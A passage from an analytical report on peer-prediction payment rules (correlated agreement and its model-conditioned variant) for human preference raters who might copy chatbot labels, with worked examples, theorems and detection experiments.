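In the running example, where careful raters and the model are each right 80% of the time, labels from two different comparisons match 50% of the time, whether or not the raters copied the model. The CA score is the chance that two labels for the same comparison match, minus that 50%.

| What the two raters do | Chance of matching | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 68% | 0.18 |
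| Both copy one fixed label | 100% | 0.50 |
| Each copies a separate run of the model, and the runs agree 90% of the time | 90% | 0.40 |
| One copies, the other works carefully | 68% | 0.18 |
| One copies a model that is right 90% of the time, the other works carefully | 74% | 0.24 |

Raters who all copy earn nearly three times as much as raters who all work. A rater who copies while the others work carefully earns exactly what they do, without the effort. Careful work is therefore not an equilibrium if it takes any effort, whatever the pay, and the same is true under simple payment for matches. If the model were right 90% of the time, careful work wouldn't be an equilibrium even for people who found it effortless. Models that outperform individual raters are plausible, as the fact-checking study described earlier showed.

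Careful work can survive as an equilibrium if the model is worse than the raters. A lone rater who copies a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.12, and careful work scores 0.06 more. If a careful comparison costs 50 cents in effort, the buyer has to pay more than $8.33 a point, three times the $2.78 that was enough when the only alternative was guessing. At that price, a careful rater with careful partners earns about a dollar a comparison after effort, while each rater would earn $4.17 if everyone copied.

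This equilibrium is also fragile, because each new copier gives the other copiers one more rater to match. The next table shows how many raters have to be copying before copying scores higher than careful work. It leaves out effort, and including it would lower the thresholds.

| How often the model is right | Lone copier's score | Share of copiers at which copying pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 0 | 26% |
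| 60% | 0.06 | 21% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.18 | any |
| 90% | 0.24 | ahead from the start |

The top row is the most worrying because once about a quarter of the raters use a model, the rest can end up using it too, even if its labels are worthless.

The scores also stop being useful for finding good raters. If half of the raters copy a model that is right 80% of the time, the copiers score 0.34 on average and the careful raters score 0.18. A buyer who kept the top-scoring half would dismiss the careful raters.

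### Nobody has to arrange it

Raters who want to agree without doing the work need a shared basis for their ratings. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students who grade one another's essays. If a whole class graded by length, the grades would agree perfectly, but the students would first have to agree to use length. In a later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), the same researchers accept that a large class probably couldn't agree on one superficial feature, though they think students who combined several might still arrive at similar grades.

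A chatbot combines all the features, so no rater has to choose one, and everyone who asks gets nearly the same answer. The proofs for CA don't cover raters who share their answers in a group chat. Consulting the same model has the same effect, but leaves no messages for a buyer to find. Economists call coordination without an agreement tacit collusion. Here raters don't even have to intend to coordinate, since each may copy the chatbot simply because it is usually right.

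How well this works depends on how closely the copies match. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the model's majority verdict about 97% of the time on one benchmark and 96% on another, so 90% agreement between two runs seems a reasonable assumption. Shuffling the order of the answers wouldn't make the copies disagree much more often. When the order was reversed, Sonnet changed its verdict on only 4% of the pairs in the first benchmark and 8.5% in the second, though GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, changed its verdict on 38% of the pairs in the second.

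*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that models were much less consistent. On the first of those benchmarks, the most consistent model it tested gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. With two answers to choose from, any two runs would therefore agree about 74% of the time. Raters who copied separate runs would then score 0.24, still more than they would score by rating carefully.

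Raters may also use different models. Two models that were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree on 68% of comparisons, the same as two careful raters, so copying would score 0.18. Several studies suggest that real models agree more than that. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels and tended to make the same errors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that when models chose which sentences in a text mattered, they agreed with one another several times more than with readers.

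*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, including how it accounts for easy questions. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a buyer using CA, because CA pays for any agreement above the rate across different comparisons.

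### Why no scoring formula can fix this

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the problem isn't specific to CA. They distinguish a "high-quality signal" (the careful judgement, in this report's terms), which a rater gets only by making an effort, from a "low-quality signal" (the cheap signal), which a rater gets at a glance. In their main model the low-quality signal takes no effort to get, is identical for every rater and is unrelated to quality, but they say the results extend to less extreme cases.

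They call a peer prediction rule "universal" if a buyer can run it with any group of three or more raters and without knowing the distribution of careful judgements. CA qualifies, as do nearly all published rules. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 method doesn't, because the buyer has to know the prior.

The first theorem is that for any universal rule that uses only raters' reports, there is a situation in which careful, honest work is not Pareto dominant. (An equilibrium is Pareto dominant if it pays every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium.) The second theorem is that if careful work takes effort and the effortless signal takes none, then for any such rule there is a situation in which every rater would be better off in an equilibrium where they all report the effortless signal.

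The proofs start with two kinds of information that raters could honestly report in equilibrium, one of which produces a better-paid pattern of answers than the other. Payments depend only on the pattern, not on what the answers are about, so a glance could produce the better-paid pattern and careful reading the worse-paid one. Careful work is then not the best-paid equilibrium, and the buyer, who sees only the answers, can't tell that this is the case.

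For the second theorem, the two patterns can be identical. Suppose that each rater who consults a chatbot has an 80% chance of seeing its usual verdict and a 20% chance of seeing the opposite, and that the usual verdict is A half the time and is unrelated to which answer is better. Two copiers will then agree on 68% of comparisons, and a group of copiers of any size will produce statistically the same pattern of answers as a group of careful raters in the running example. Any rule must therefore pay both groups the same on average, even though the copiers put in less effort.

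These theorems say only that every rule has some situation in which it fails, which needn't trouble a buyer whose raters are in a different one. Gao and colleagues therefore also checked the rules from a dozen papers individually. They assumed a cheap signal that all raters share, with each possible answer equally common, and found that reporting it paid at least as well as honest work under every rule, even before counting effort. Under CA, if there are k possible answers, everyone who copies such a signal scores

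1 − 1/k

That score is 0.50 for a choice between two answers and 0.83 for a six-step scale like HelpSteer3's. Honest raters can reach those scores only if they always agree. Under one version of the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer, copying and honest work earn the same before effort is counted.

A real chatbot's ratings can be consistent but not very useful. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on repeated ratings 97.3% of the time, but its scores for writing correlated at only 0.16 with people's. Another small model was less consistent but agreed better with people overall. Raters choosing a model to copy under CA would have reason to prefer LLaMA-3-8B.

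### Asking raters to predict one another

Some rules ask raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. A copier can score higher on these predictions than a rater who has thought carefully about the task, because a copier who expects everyone else to copy can easily predict their answers. In the running example, a careful rater who has chosen A can forecast only a 68% chance that another careful rater will agree. Under the Brier rule, which scores probability forecasts, that forecast earns 0.56 on average. If everyone copies the same fixed label, a copier forecasts 100% agreement, is always right and earns the maximum of 1. Of the papers Gao and colleagues examined, five use predictions, and they find the same weakness in all five.

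Their theorems don't cover Prelec's original Bayesian truth serum, because its guarantee requires an infinite number of raters. The serum does better against perfect copies because it rewards judgements that are more common than raters predicted. If everyone submits the same label and expects the others to do so, no judgement is more common than predicted. Copiers therefore earn zero for their judgements, while careful raters in the running example earn about 0.13 on Prelec's logarithmic scale.

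That protection depends on the copies being identical. If two runs of the chatbot agree only 82% of the time, and the raters know this, its usual verdict will be more common than they predict, much as the right answer is among careful raters. Their judgements then earn about 0.15. Prelec's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each rater has only one kind of information to report.

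### Paying for what the cheap answer leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept that the effects are "devastating" for earlier rules, which treat all information alike, and try to repair those rules. They propose paying a rater little for information that anyone could get with little effort, and much more for what careful work adds.

The buyer needs a way to distinguish low-effort answers from high-effort ones, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people who make more effort know what people who make less would say. In their example, people are asked which American state is closest to Africa. Most guess Florida. Someone who looks it up finds that the answer is Maine and can also predict that most people will say Florida, but someone who guessed Florida can't predict that others will say Maine. If raters report the low-effort answer as well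 as their own, the buyer can tell which is which by seeing who can report both.

Kong and Schoenebeck's main example is again essay grading, with three levels of effort. A student can check an essay's length, judge the writing, or read it closely enough to judge its quality, and a student who does one of these also learns what the easier ones would show. Good writing and good quality go together in 80% of essays. Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information to measure how much a student's observations reveal about a classmate's. The total is 0.9305 if the student reads closely and 0.9190 if the student stops at the writing. If the rule simply rewarded mutual information, a student who never judged the quality would get almost 99% of the full reward.

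So they pay for each level separately, counting only what it adds to the levels below. Given a classmate's views on length and writing, close reading reveals 0.0115 about the classmate's view of the quality, compared with 0.0041 for someone who stopped at the writing, so the gap is nearly threefold instead of about 1%. For tasks with a few possible answers, a buyer can do this with a version of CA that compares only essays that are alike on the easily judged features, such as essays with no typos.

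Because the remaining amounts are tiny, the buyer has to multiply them by a large number. Suppose close reading takes 5 units of effort for two of ten students and 10 units for the other eight. In the cheapest scheme that Kong and Schoenebeck find, the multiplier is about 0.56 for writing and 424 for quality. The two efficient students earn just enough to make up for the effort of close reading, and the other eight are better off doing nothing. The scheme needs at least two students who read closely, because it pays each by comparison with the other.

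A multiplier of 424 also turns small estimation errors into large errors in a rater's pay, because the buyer has to estimate these small amounts of information from a limited number of answers. One version of the rule infers the ordering of effort levels from the answers, but its proof assumes that each rater does an infinite number of tasks.

The assumption about effort only partly holds with AI. Reading two answers carefully doesn't tell a rater which one a chatbot would choose. The rater could easily ask the chatbot, but in the fact-checking and safety studies described earlier, people who saw a model's suggestions or reasoning often became worse at catching its mistakes. Asking careful raters to look up the chatbot's choice could therefore damage the judgement the buyer is paying for, unless the raters record their own choice first.

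Raters could also defeat the rule together. Reporting the low-effort answer is optional, and in the version for small numbers of tasks, the rule falls back on ordinary agreement if no one else has reported one. If raters all submitted the chatbot's label as careful work and left the low-effort answer blank, their answers would again match every time. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is rewarded when the other raters are honest, which isn't the case here. They also acknowledge that their assumption can fail if less sophisticated raters agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, which a careful rater would have no reason to look at.

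In 2018 they suggested in passing that the buyer could avoid some of these difficulties by getting the low-effort answers from another source, such as graders given only 15 seconds per essay, or machine learning. A buyer today can put every comparison to the same chatbots that raters use.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorems are about pay, and don't predict that raters will copy. Most people in the Halloween experiment told the truth when their pay was flat, and some feedback raters will do careful work because they take pride in it or believe the results matter. But if a buyer relies on such people, the scoring rule isn't producing their effort, and CA may pay them less than their colleagues who copy.

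The theorems also leave open the possibility that a rule works in some settings. They are compatible with Shnayder and colleagues' condition for CA to be safe, which is that careful judgement scores higher than anything else raters could report. But once effort is taken into account, careful judgement has to score enough higher to make the effort worthwhile, and a buyer can't check this without some idea of what the raters might be copying.

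The theorems don't cover rules that aren't universal, but those rules aren't necessarily safe, because knowing what careful work looks like isn't enough if raters can imitate it. Under the 2005 method, the buyer knows that careful raters agree 68% of the time. If everyone copies one label, each rater earns 0.80 per comparison under the Brier rule, compared with 0.56 for honest work. The buyer could spot this crude copying, because raters who work independently don't agree on everything. But if each copier reversed one label in five at random, their agreement would fall to 68%, and nobody could tell them from careful raters by their answers alone. This arrangement might not last, because each copier would be tempted to stop reversing labels in order to match the others more often.

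These copiers can't make their answers independent of the chatbot's. A buyer who has the chatbot's labels can see that four out of five of the copiers' answers match them, whereas careful raters in the running example match on only 68%. Both theorems assume that the buyer has no such information about the cheap signal. Zhang and colleagues base their rule on it, and unlike Kong and Schoenebeck, they don't need careful raters to know what the chatbot would say.

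The other kind of outside information is about the right answer. If a trusted person judges some of the comparisons, a rater who copies a bad label can lose money no matter how many colleagues submitted the same one. Gao and colleagues take this approach. They argue that a buyer needs fewer of these checks if it pays a flat rate for unchecked answers than if it scores raters against one another.

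## Can a score subtract what the model already knows?

A buyer can get ratings from the same chatbot that raters might copy. But the buyer can't simply penalise raters for agreeing with the chatbot, because careful raters usually agree with it too (on 68% of comparisons in the running example). A rater could also avoid the penalty by submitting the opposite of the chatbot's choice.

Zhang and colleagues propose paying raters for agreeing with each other more than the model's label can explain. Their rule, conditioned correlated agreement (conditioned CA), applies correlated agreement separately to the comparisons that the buyer's model labelled A and to those it labelled B. (The conference version of the paper has a slightly different title, *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025).)

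### Scoring within groups

The buyer scores each rater as follows:

1. Run an AI model on the comparisons and sort them into groups by the label it gives.
2. For each comparison the rater answered, pick at random a second rater who also answered it. Score 1 if their answers match and 0 if not.
3. Pick at random another comparison from the same group that the second rater answered. Subtract 1 if the second rater's answer there matches the first rater's answer to the original comparison.
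4. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

If there are two possible answers, a match means giving the same answer. If there are more than two, the buyer estimates a separate sign table for each group, much as in plain CA.

Among the comparisons that the model labelled A, a rater who copies the model always answers A, and correlated agreement gives nothing to a rater who always gives the same answer. Careful raters still score above zero, because the model is wrong on a fifth of these comparisons and they tend to reject the same wrong labels. Two careful raters give the same answer to the same comparison 68% of the time. Each of them chooses A on 68% of the comparisons in this group, so their answers to two different comparisons match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time, and their score is the difference between the two rates, 0.115.

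| What the two raters do | Plain CA | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| Both copy one fixed label | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies, the other works carefully | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 0 | 0 |

Careful raters lose about a third of their score, the part of their agreement that the model's label already accounts for, while copiers lose all of theirs. If a careful comparison costs a rater 50 cents in effort, careful work is an equilibrium at any price above $4.34 a point. Under plain CA, no price was high enough.

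### When two runs of the model differ

That calculation assumes the buyer and the copiers see the same label, but a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the model has an underlying answer that is right 80% of the time, and each run differs from it about 5% of the time, so any two runs agree 90% of the time. The buyer groups the comparisons by the answers from one run, and each copier submits the answers from another.

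| What the two raters do | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0.128 |
| Both copy separate runs | 0.080 |
| One copies, the other works carefully | 0.032 |

Copiers now earn something because the buyer's run is sometimes the odd one out. When that happens, two copiers will usually both have the model's underlying answer, and they match each other while disagreeing with the buyer's label. From the buyer's side this looks like two people catching the same mistake. (Careful raters also gain slightly, because a single run is right only about 77% of the time and so accounts for less of their agreement.)

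Careful work still scores highest, but it takes 50 cents of effort per comparison. If everyone else is careful, a rater who switches to copying loses 0.096 points, so a price of $5.21 a point is enough to cover that effort. At that price, though, raters would each earn 42 cents per comparison if they all copied, and only 17 cents after effort if they were all careful. The buyer has to pay more than $10.38 a point before raters are better off all being careful than all copying. Copying by everyone also remains an equilibrium at any price, because a lone careful rater among copiers scores 0.032, while each copier scores 0.080.

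The rule discourages copying much better than plain CA when some raters copy and others work carefully. Leaving effort aside, copying scores higher than careful work only once about two thirds of the other raters are copying. Under plain CA, with a model this accurate, copying scored higher however few of the others copied.

Copiers still score above zero mostly because the buyer runs the model only once. If the buyer ran it five times on each comparison and grouped by the majority label, the score for copying would fall from 0.080 to about 0.002 in this example. Zhang and colleagues condition on one run, so their experiments don't show how much this would help in practice. Real runs may also differ for reasons that are harder to model, such as how each rater words the prompt.

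### Copying the answer, or blending it with your own

The rule's guarantee is easier to secure against naive strategies, where a rater works carefully on some tasks and copies or guesses on the rest, than against blends. In a blend, the rater combines a careful judgement with the model's answer, for instance by saying yes if either one is yes. A blend saves no effort, but a rater may still use one to raise their score.

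To rule out every strategy, including blends, the paper needs two strong conditions. First, once the buyer knows its own model's label, a rater's copy says almost nothing more about the right answer. Second, once the buyer knows both its label and the right answer, two raters' copies say almost nothing about each other. Theorem 4.3 then limits how much any strategy can add to the expected score of honest work:

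(ε + ε_i + ε_j) k² + (ε_i + ε_j) k³

Here k is the number of possible answers. The terms ε_i and ε_j are the largest leftover links between each rater's copy and the right answer, and ε is the largest leftover link between the two copies. Each is the difference between the probability that a pair of values occurs together and what that probability would be if the two were independent. The theorem applies only if the honest score is larger than the whole expression.

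That requirement is hard to meet. With two possible answers and leftover links of one percentage point each, the expression equals 0.28, more than twice the honest score of 0.115. For the theorem to apply to the running example, the links would have to be below about 0.4 percentage points, and smaller still on a scale with more steps. The limit is cautious, though. In the noisy version of the example, the links exceed it, yet no way of combining a careful judgement with a run of the model beats honest reporting.

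Blends can outscore honesty in other cases, and Proposition 4.4 is meant to show that the buyer can't simply drop the conditions. It constructs such a case for any leftover link of size d between two copies, up to a quarter. One rater's careful "no" perfectly predicts the other's, but a careful "yes" does not. The cheap signal is reliable in the opposite way, and the blend uses the reliable half of each. If d is 0.1, honest raters score 0.28 and blenders 0.32. The numbers in this case break one of the paper's own assumptions, that a rater's judgement and cheap signal are connected only through the right answer.

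The conclusion still holds, because a simpler example satisfies that assumption. Suppose that, within one of the buyer's groups, careful raters always agree with one another and say yes to 65% of the tasks. The raters can use a chatbot that the buyer didn't run. For each task, it gives every rater the same label. It labels 70% of the tasks yes, and its labels are unrelated to the careful answers.

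| What both raters report | How often they say yes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Their careful judgement | 65% | 0.455 |
| The chatbot's label | 70% | 0.42 |
| Yes only if both the judgement and the chatbot say yes | 45.5% | 0.496 |

Raters who blend earn more because their answers split more evenly between yes and no. They still match on every shared task, but their answers to different tasks match less often, so the buyer subtracts less. The buyer therefore pays more for answers that are partly noise.

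A much weaker condition, which the paper calls Assumption 4.5, is enough against naive strategies alone. Within the buyer's groups, two careful raters must agree beyond chance more than two copiers do, and more than a copier and a careful rater do. If so, careful work by everyone has a higher expected score than any combination of naive strategies. This is because when raters copy on some tasks and work on others, their score is a weighted average of those three cases and zero, so it can't exceed the largest. The noisy running example meets the condition, since 0.128 is more than both 0.080 and 0.032. The example in which blending pays also meets it, so the condition doesn't protect against blends. It also ignores effort, so a buyer who meets it may still have to pay a high price per point.

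### Do people agree on more than the model knows?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the weak condition holds in two collections of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second was closer to feedback work and had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts rated each comparison on a five-step scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", with a tie in the middle.

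In the paper, five models then each labeled everything three times. They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and small open models from Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi) and the French company Mistral. One run stood in for the buyer's label, and the other two stood in for raters who had copied.

The strong conditions did not hold. Even when the same model produced both the buyer's label and the copies, the copies agreed with one another, and with people, more than the buyer's label could explain. The failure was much milder for hatefulness, where the leftover agreement between copies was mostly close to zero.

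The weak condition mostly held, as long as the buyer used the same model as the copier. Copies then always agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of copies with pairs of people in 100 combinations of models and labelling questions. The people agreed more in 99 of them, and the exception was GPT-4 on preference comparisons. The table gives the preference results when the buyer and both copiers used the same model. Its figures are half the published ones, to match the running example's scale.

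| Model | Two copies | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.113 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4 | 0.128 | 0.113 |
| Gemma | 0.123 | 0.142 |
| Mistral | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Phi | 0.124 | 0.142 |

The one failure in a hundred matters because it involves the strongest of the five models and the task most important here. The other margins on preferences are thin as well. With GPT-3.5, people lead by about 0.02 points. If a careful comparison takes 50 cents' worth of effort, the buyer would have to pay about $24 a point to make a careful crowd better off than a copying one.

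Without conditioning, GPT-4's preference labels were more strongly related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other, so an expert paid under plain CA would have earned more by copying GPT-4. After conditioning on a separate GPT-4 run, the experts clearly scored higher than GPT-4.

### Finding copiers in a simulated crowd

The paper tested detection by replacing some of the real raters with three types of simulated cheater. Some copied a model on every task, some answered at random in the same proportions as the dataset, and some gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The researchers then scored everyone and measured the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

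They compared conditioned CA with four other methods. The first two were output agreement and plain CA. The third, expectation-maximisation, starts from a rough guess at the right answers, estimates each rater's accuracy as if that guess were right, uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. The fourth pays two raters only when they give the same answer and it differs from the buyer's model's answer.

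The table gives the average AUC on preference comparisons. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile across simulated crowds with different mixes of cheaters.

| Model that cheaters copied | Output agreement | Plain CA | Expectation-maximisation | Matches that differ from the model | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.77) |
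| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.76) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma | 0.80 (0.58) | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.92 (0.86) |
| Phi | 0.85 (0.68) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.93 (0.88) |

Expectation-maximisation did as well as conditioned CA or better with each of the four weaker models, and it doesn't require the buyer to run a model. Those models often disagreed with people, so their copiers stood out as inaccurate. GPT-4's copiers agreed with people and with one another, and expectation-maximisation gives higher accuracy scores to raters who agree in this way. In a tenth of the crowds with GPT-4 copiers, all four alternatives were more likely to rank a cheater above an honest rater than the reverse. Conditioned CA was worth using against GPT-4 copiers,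 the case most like copying a good chatbot today.

Results on the social media comments were more mixed. With GPT-4 copiers, conditioned CA was only slightly ahead of plain CA on average (0.85 against 0.84 for hatefulness, 0.94 against 0.92 for offensiveness and 0.91 against 0.89 for toxicity). Over all 20 combinations of models and labelling questions, it had the best average or tied for it in 15. Its advantage was larger in the bad cases. Its worst-tenth figure never fell below 0.71, compared with lows of 0.43 for plain CA and 0.41 for expectation-maximisation. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of cheaters to expect might well accept a slightly lower average in exchange for better results in the bad cases.

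Paying for matches that differ from the model had the lowest minimum of any method, at 0.24, though it seems like a simpler way to do the same job. The running example suggests why. Two careful raters give the same answer and contradict the model on 16% of comparisons. A coin-flipper paired with a careful rater also does this on 16%, so the coin-flipper and the careful rater get the same score. A rater who always submits the opposite of the model's label, paired with a careful rater, does this on 32% and gets twice the careful rater's score. Under conditioned CA, that rater scores zero because they give the same answer to everything in a group.

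Conditioned CA did well against GPT-4 copiers on preferences, even though this was the one combination in which copies agreed with each other more than people did. Copiers made up at most a fifth of each crowd, so most of their scores came from comparisons with people or with other kinds of cheater. In a crowd of mostly GPT-4 copiers, the copiers could have scored higher than the people. The AUC also counts all three types of cheater together, so part of it comes from catching random and repetitive answers, which older rules can do too.

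An AUC of 0.85 would be a weak basis for dismissing anyone. Suppose 15 out of 100 raters are cheating, and honest raters' and cheaters' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the buyer drops the 15 lowest scorers, about seven of them will be honest. Zhang and colleagues found that some real raters scored below the cheaters' average. They suggest these raters may also have been cheating, or may have been given unusually hard comparisons.

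More data on each rater would help. In the noisy running example, a careful rater outscores a lone copier about 85% of the time after 100 comparisons if the buyer uses one penalty task per comparison. Averaging over all the available penalty tasks raises this to about 96%.

### When the buyer runs the wrong model

The buyer doesn't know which chatbot a secret copier used, so they may condition on the wrong one. Suppose every copier uses one model, the buyer conditions on another, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Copiers then score 0.435 and careful raters 0.115, an even larger ratio than under plain CA.

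Real models make many of the same mistakes, which helps the buyer, though perhaps not enough. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in a safety dataset, and that even models from the same family disagreed. If the buyer's model and the copiers' model agree on 85% of comparisons, the copiers in the running example still score 0.255. The two models would have to agree on about 94% for careful work to score higher than copying.

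Zhang and colleagues suggest running every model that raters might use, calculating a score for each, and keeping the lowest. A careful rater should do reasonably well whichever model the buyer conditions on, while a copier should do badly on at least one. In the running example, conditioning on the right model reduces the copiers' score to zero and leaves careful raters at 0.115. They tested this with cheaters who chose at random between two models, and it was again the most robust method. But the buyer's list in that test included both models. A rater who used a third would have been scored only against the wrong ones, and adding models to the list gives honest raters more chances of an unlucky low score.

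Copiers who each use a different model are less of a threat, because expectation-maximisation can often pick them out as outliers.

The buyer doesn't need AI labels for every task. In tests with 15% of raters copying, labelling half of the tasks was enough for conditioned CA to beat plain CA in every case except hatefulness with GPT-3.5, where it had no advantage even when every task was labelled. Where the model's answers were very different from people's, labelling a fifth could be enough. But AI labels are cheap compared with a person's time, so a buyer would probably do better to label every task and spend any savings on repeat runs or more models.

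### Written critiques

Feedback raters often have to explain their choices, and a version of the same idea works on text. Zhang and colleagues tried it on peer reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into a list of 19 numbers, one for each aspect of a paper such as its clarity or the novelty of its method, with 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for no comment. The buyer does the same with a review written by its own AI, and removes from each human review whatever points in the same direction:

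x′ = x − (x · u) u

Here x is the reviewer's list of numbers, and u is the AI review's list, scaled to length one. A reviewer's score is the similarity between what remains of their review after the subtraction and what remains of other people's reviews of the same paper. Simulated cheats submitted either AI-written reviews produced with a different prompt or lists of random numbers. The subtraction detected them better than plain similarity did, and more reliably than penalising resemblance to the AI's review.

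The theorems don't cover this version. The paper describes it as a first step with a lot of room for improvement, partly because human reviews of the same submission overlap so little. A rater's two-sentence reason for preferring one chatbot answer would give the buyer even less to compare, although a rater who works for months writes many such reasons.

### Who counted as honest

Nobody was paid under conditioned CA in any of these tests. The cheaters were simulated and followed fixed rules regardless of their scores. The results therefore show whether a buyer could find copiers in data it already has, but not whether raters would stop copying if their pay depended on the score.

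The experiments also assume that every original rater was careful, but some of the workers who judged the social media comments may not have been. The preference comparisons come from a paper published in October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, so some of those raters could have used a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers in two other feedback datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. If careless raters lean the same way, they can agree with one another beyond what the model's label explains, which would raise their conditioned CA scores.

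The score also doesn't separate copying from sensible use of AI. Suppose a rater reads both answers closely, forms a view, and then consults a chatbot. If they switch to the chatbot's choice in half of the cases where they disagree with it, and their partners are careful, they score 0.058 in the running example. A rater who copies the chatbot on half of the comparisons without reading them, and judges the other half carefully, gets the same score. If a rater instead uses a chatbot to run code or find sources, and this raises their own accuracy from 80% to 90%, their score rises from 0.115 to 0.154, provided their remaining mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

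Conditioned CA measures what a rater's label adds to the model's label, however the rater produced it. A buyer who wants independent evidence could reasonably pay for that, but a low score doesn't prove that the rater was shirking. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of telling harmful copying from useful collaboration.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since, or tried the rule on paid raters. Related work in 2026 has mostly tried to estimate the right label when sources copy one another or share a bias. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) adds a correction for dependence to the statistical model behind expectation-maximisation, for AI agents built on the same underlying model. *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations when people and AI judges agree, that the label is right or that they share a bias, and updates both as new judgements come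 in. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score AI models by how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. None of the three is a method for paying raters.

The age of the five models is a more serious gap. The paper concludes that people's labels have patterns of agreement that no model reproduces, but it tested nothing stronger than GPT-4, which came closest to breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, any agreement remaining among raters after conditioning may no longer reflect the right answer, and the rule could pay people for making the same mistakes.

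## What happens when raters and the model tend to give the same answers?

Conditioned CA pays raters for agreement that the model's label can't explain. The more accurate the model is, and the more its mistakes resemble people's, the less of that agreement there is. Beyond a certain point, raters earn more if they all copy the model than if they all do the rating themselves. In the extreme case, no calculation on the labels can distinguish a copier from a careful rater.

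### A better model leaves less to pay for

In the noisy version of the running example, the model has an underlying answer for each comparison, and any two runs agree 90% of the time. The buyer groups the comparisons by the answers from one run, and copiers submit answers from other runs. Suppose the underlying answer is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, while careful raters are still right 80% of the time.

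| What the two raters do | Underlying answer right 80% of the time | Underlying answer right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| Both copy separate runs | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| One copies, the other works carefully | 0.032 | 0.048 |

If p is how often the buyer's run is right, two careful raters score

0.72 × p × (1 − p)

Careful raters earn their score by rejecting the same wrong labels. They have fewer to reject when p, the rate at which the underlying answer is right, rises from 77% to 90%. The copiers' score stays at 0.080 because it depends only on how often the model's runs differ from one another. Copying together scores higher than careful work once p reaches about 92%.

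Careful work is still an equilibrium if the pay is high enough, because a rater who alone switches to copying sees their score drop from 0.063 to 0.048. But that gap is so small that the buyer has to pay about $33 a point to cover 50 cents of effort, compared with $5.21 before. At that price, each rater earns $1.60 a comparison after effort if everyone is careful and $2.66 if everyone copies, and paying more per point widens the difference. Leaving effort aside, copying also now scores higher than careful work once about a third of the other raters copy, instead of two thirds.

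The buyer can fix part of this by running the model more times. As before, when answers are grouped by the majority label of five runs, a copying crowd scores almost zero. The careful crowd's score also falls, to 0.035, and a price of about $15 a point is then enough. But the careful crowd's score keeps shrinking as the model improves. With a noiseless label that is right 99% of the time, the score is 0.007 and the price needed is about $70 a point.

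The falling score partly reflects a drop in the value of the rater's work. When the model is right on 95 comparisons out of 100, a careful rater will disagree with it on about 23 and be right on only four of those. A buyer who wants accuracy might reasonably pay less for such ratings, but one who wants the public to have a say in how the system behaves still needs people to do the judging.

### What labels alone can't show

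Gao and colleagues' theorems assume that the buyer knows nothing about the signal that raters can get with little effort. A buyer who has labels from its own models can still face the same limit. If a copier's labels relate to the other raters' labels and to the buyer's exactly as a careful rater's would, no score can distinguish the copier from the careful rater, however many labels the buyer collects.

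This could happen if a rater in the running example used a model that the buyer hadn't run. If that model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of everyone else's, its labels are statistically the same as a careful person's. A rater who copies it therefore scores 0.115 under conditioned CA, as careful raters do. A buyer who only wants evidence about which answer is better loses little from this one copier. A second rater who copied the same model would match the first on every comparison, which should look suspicious.

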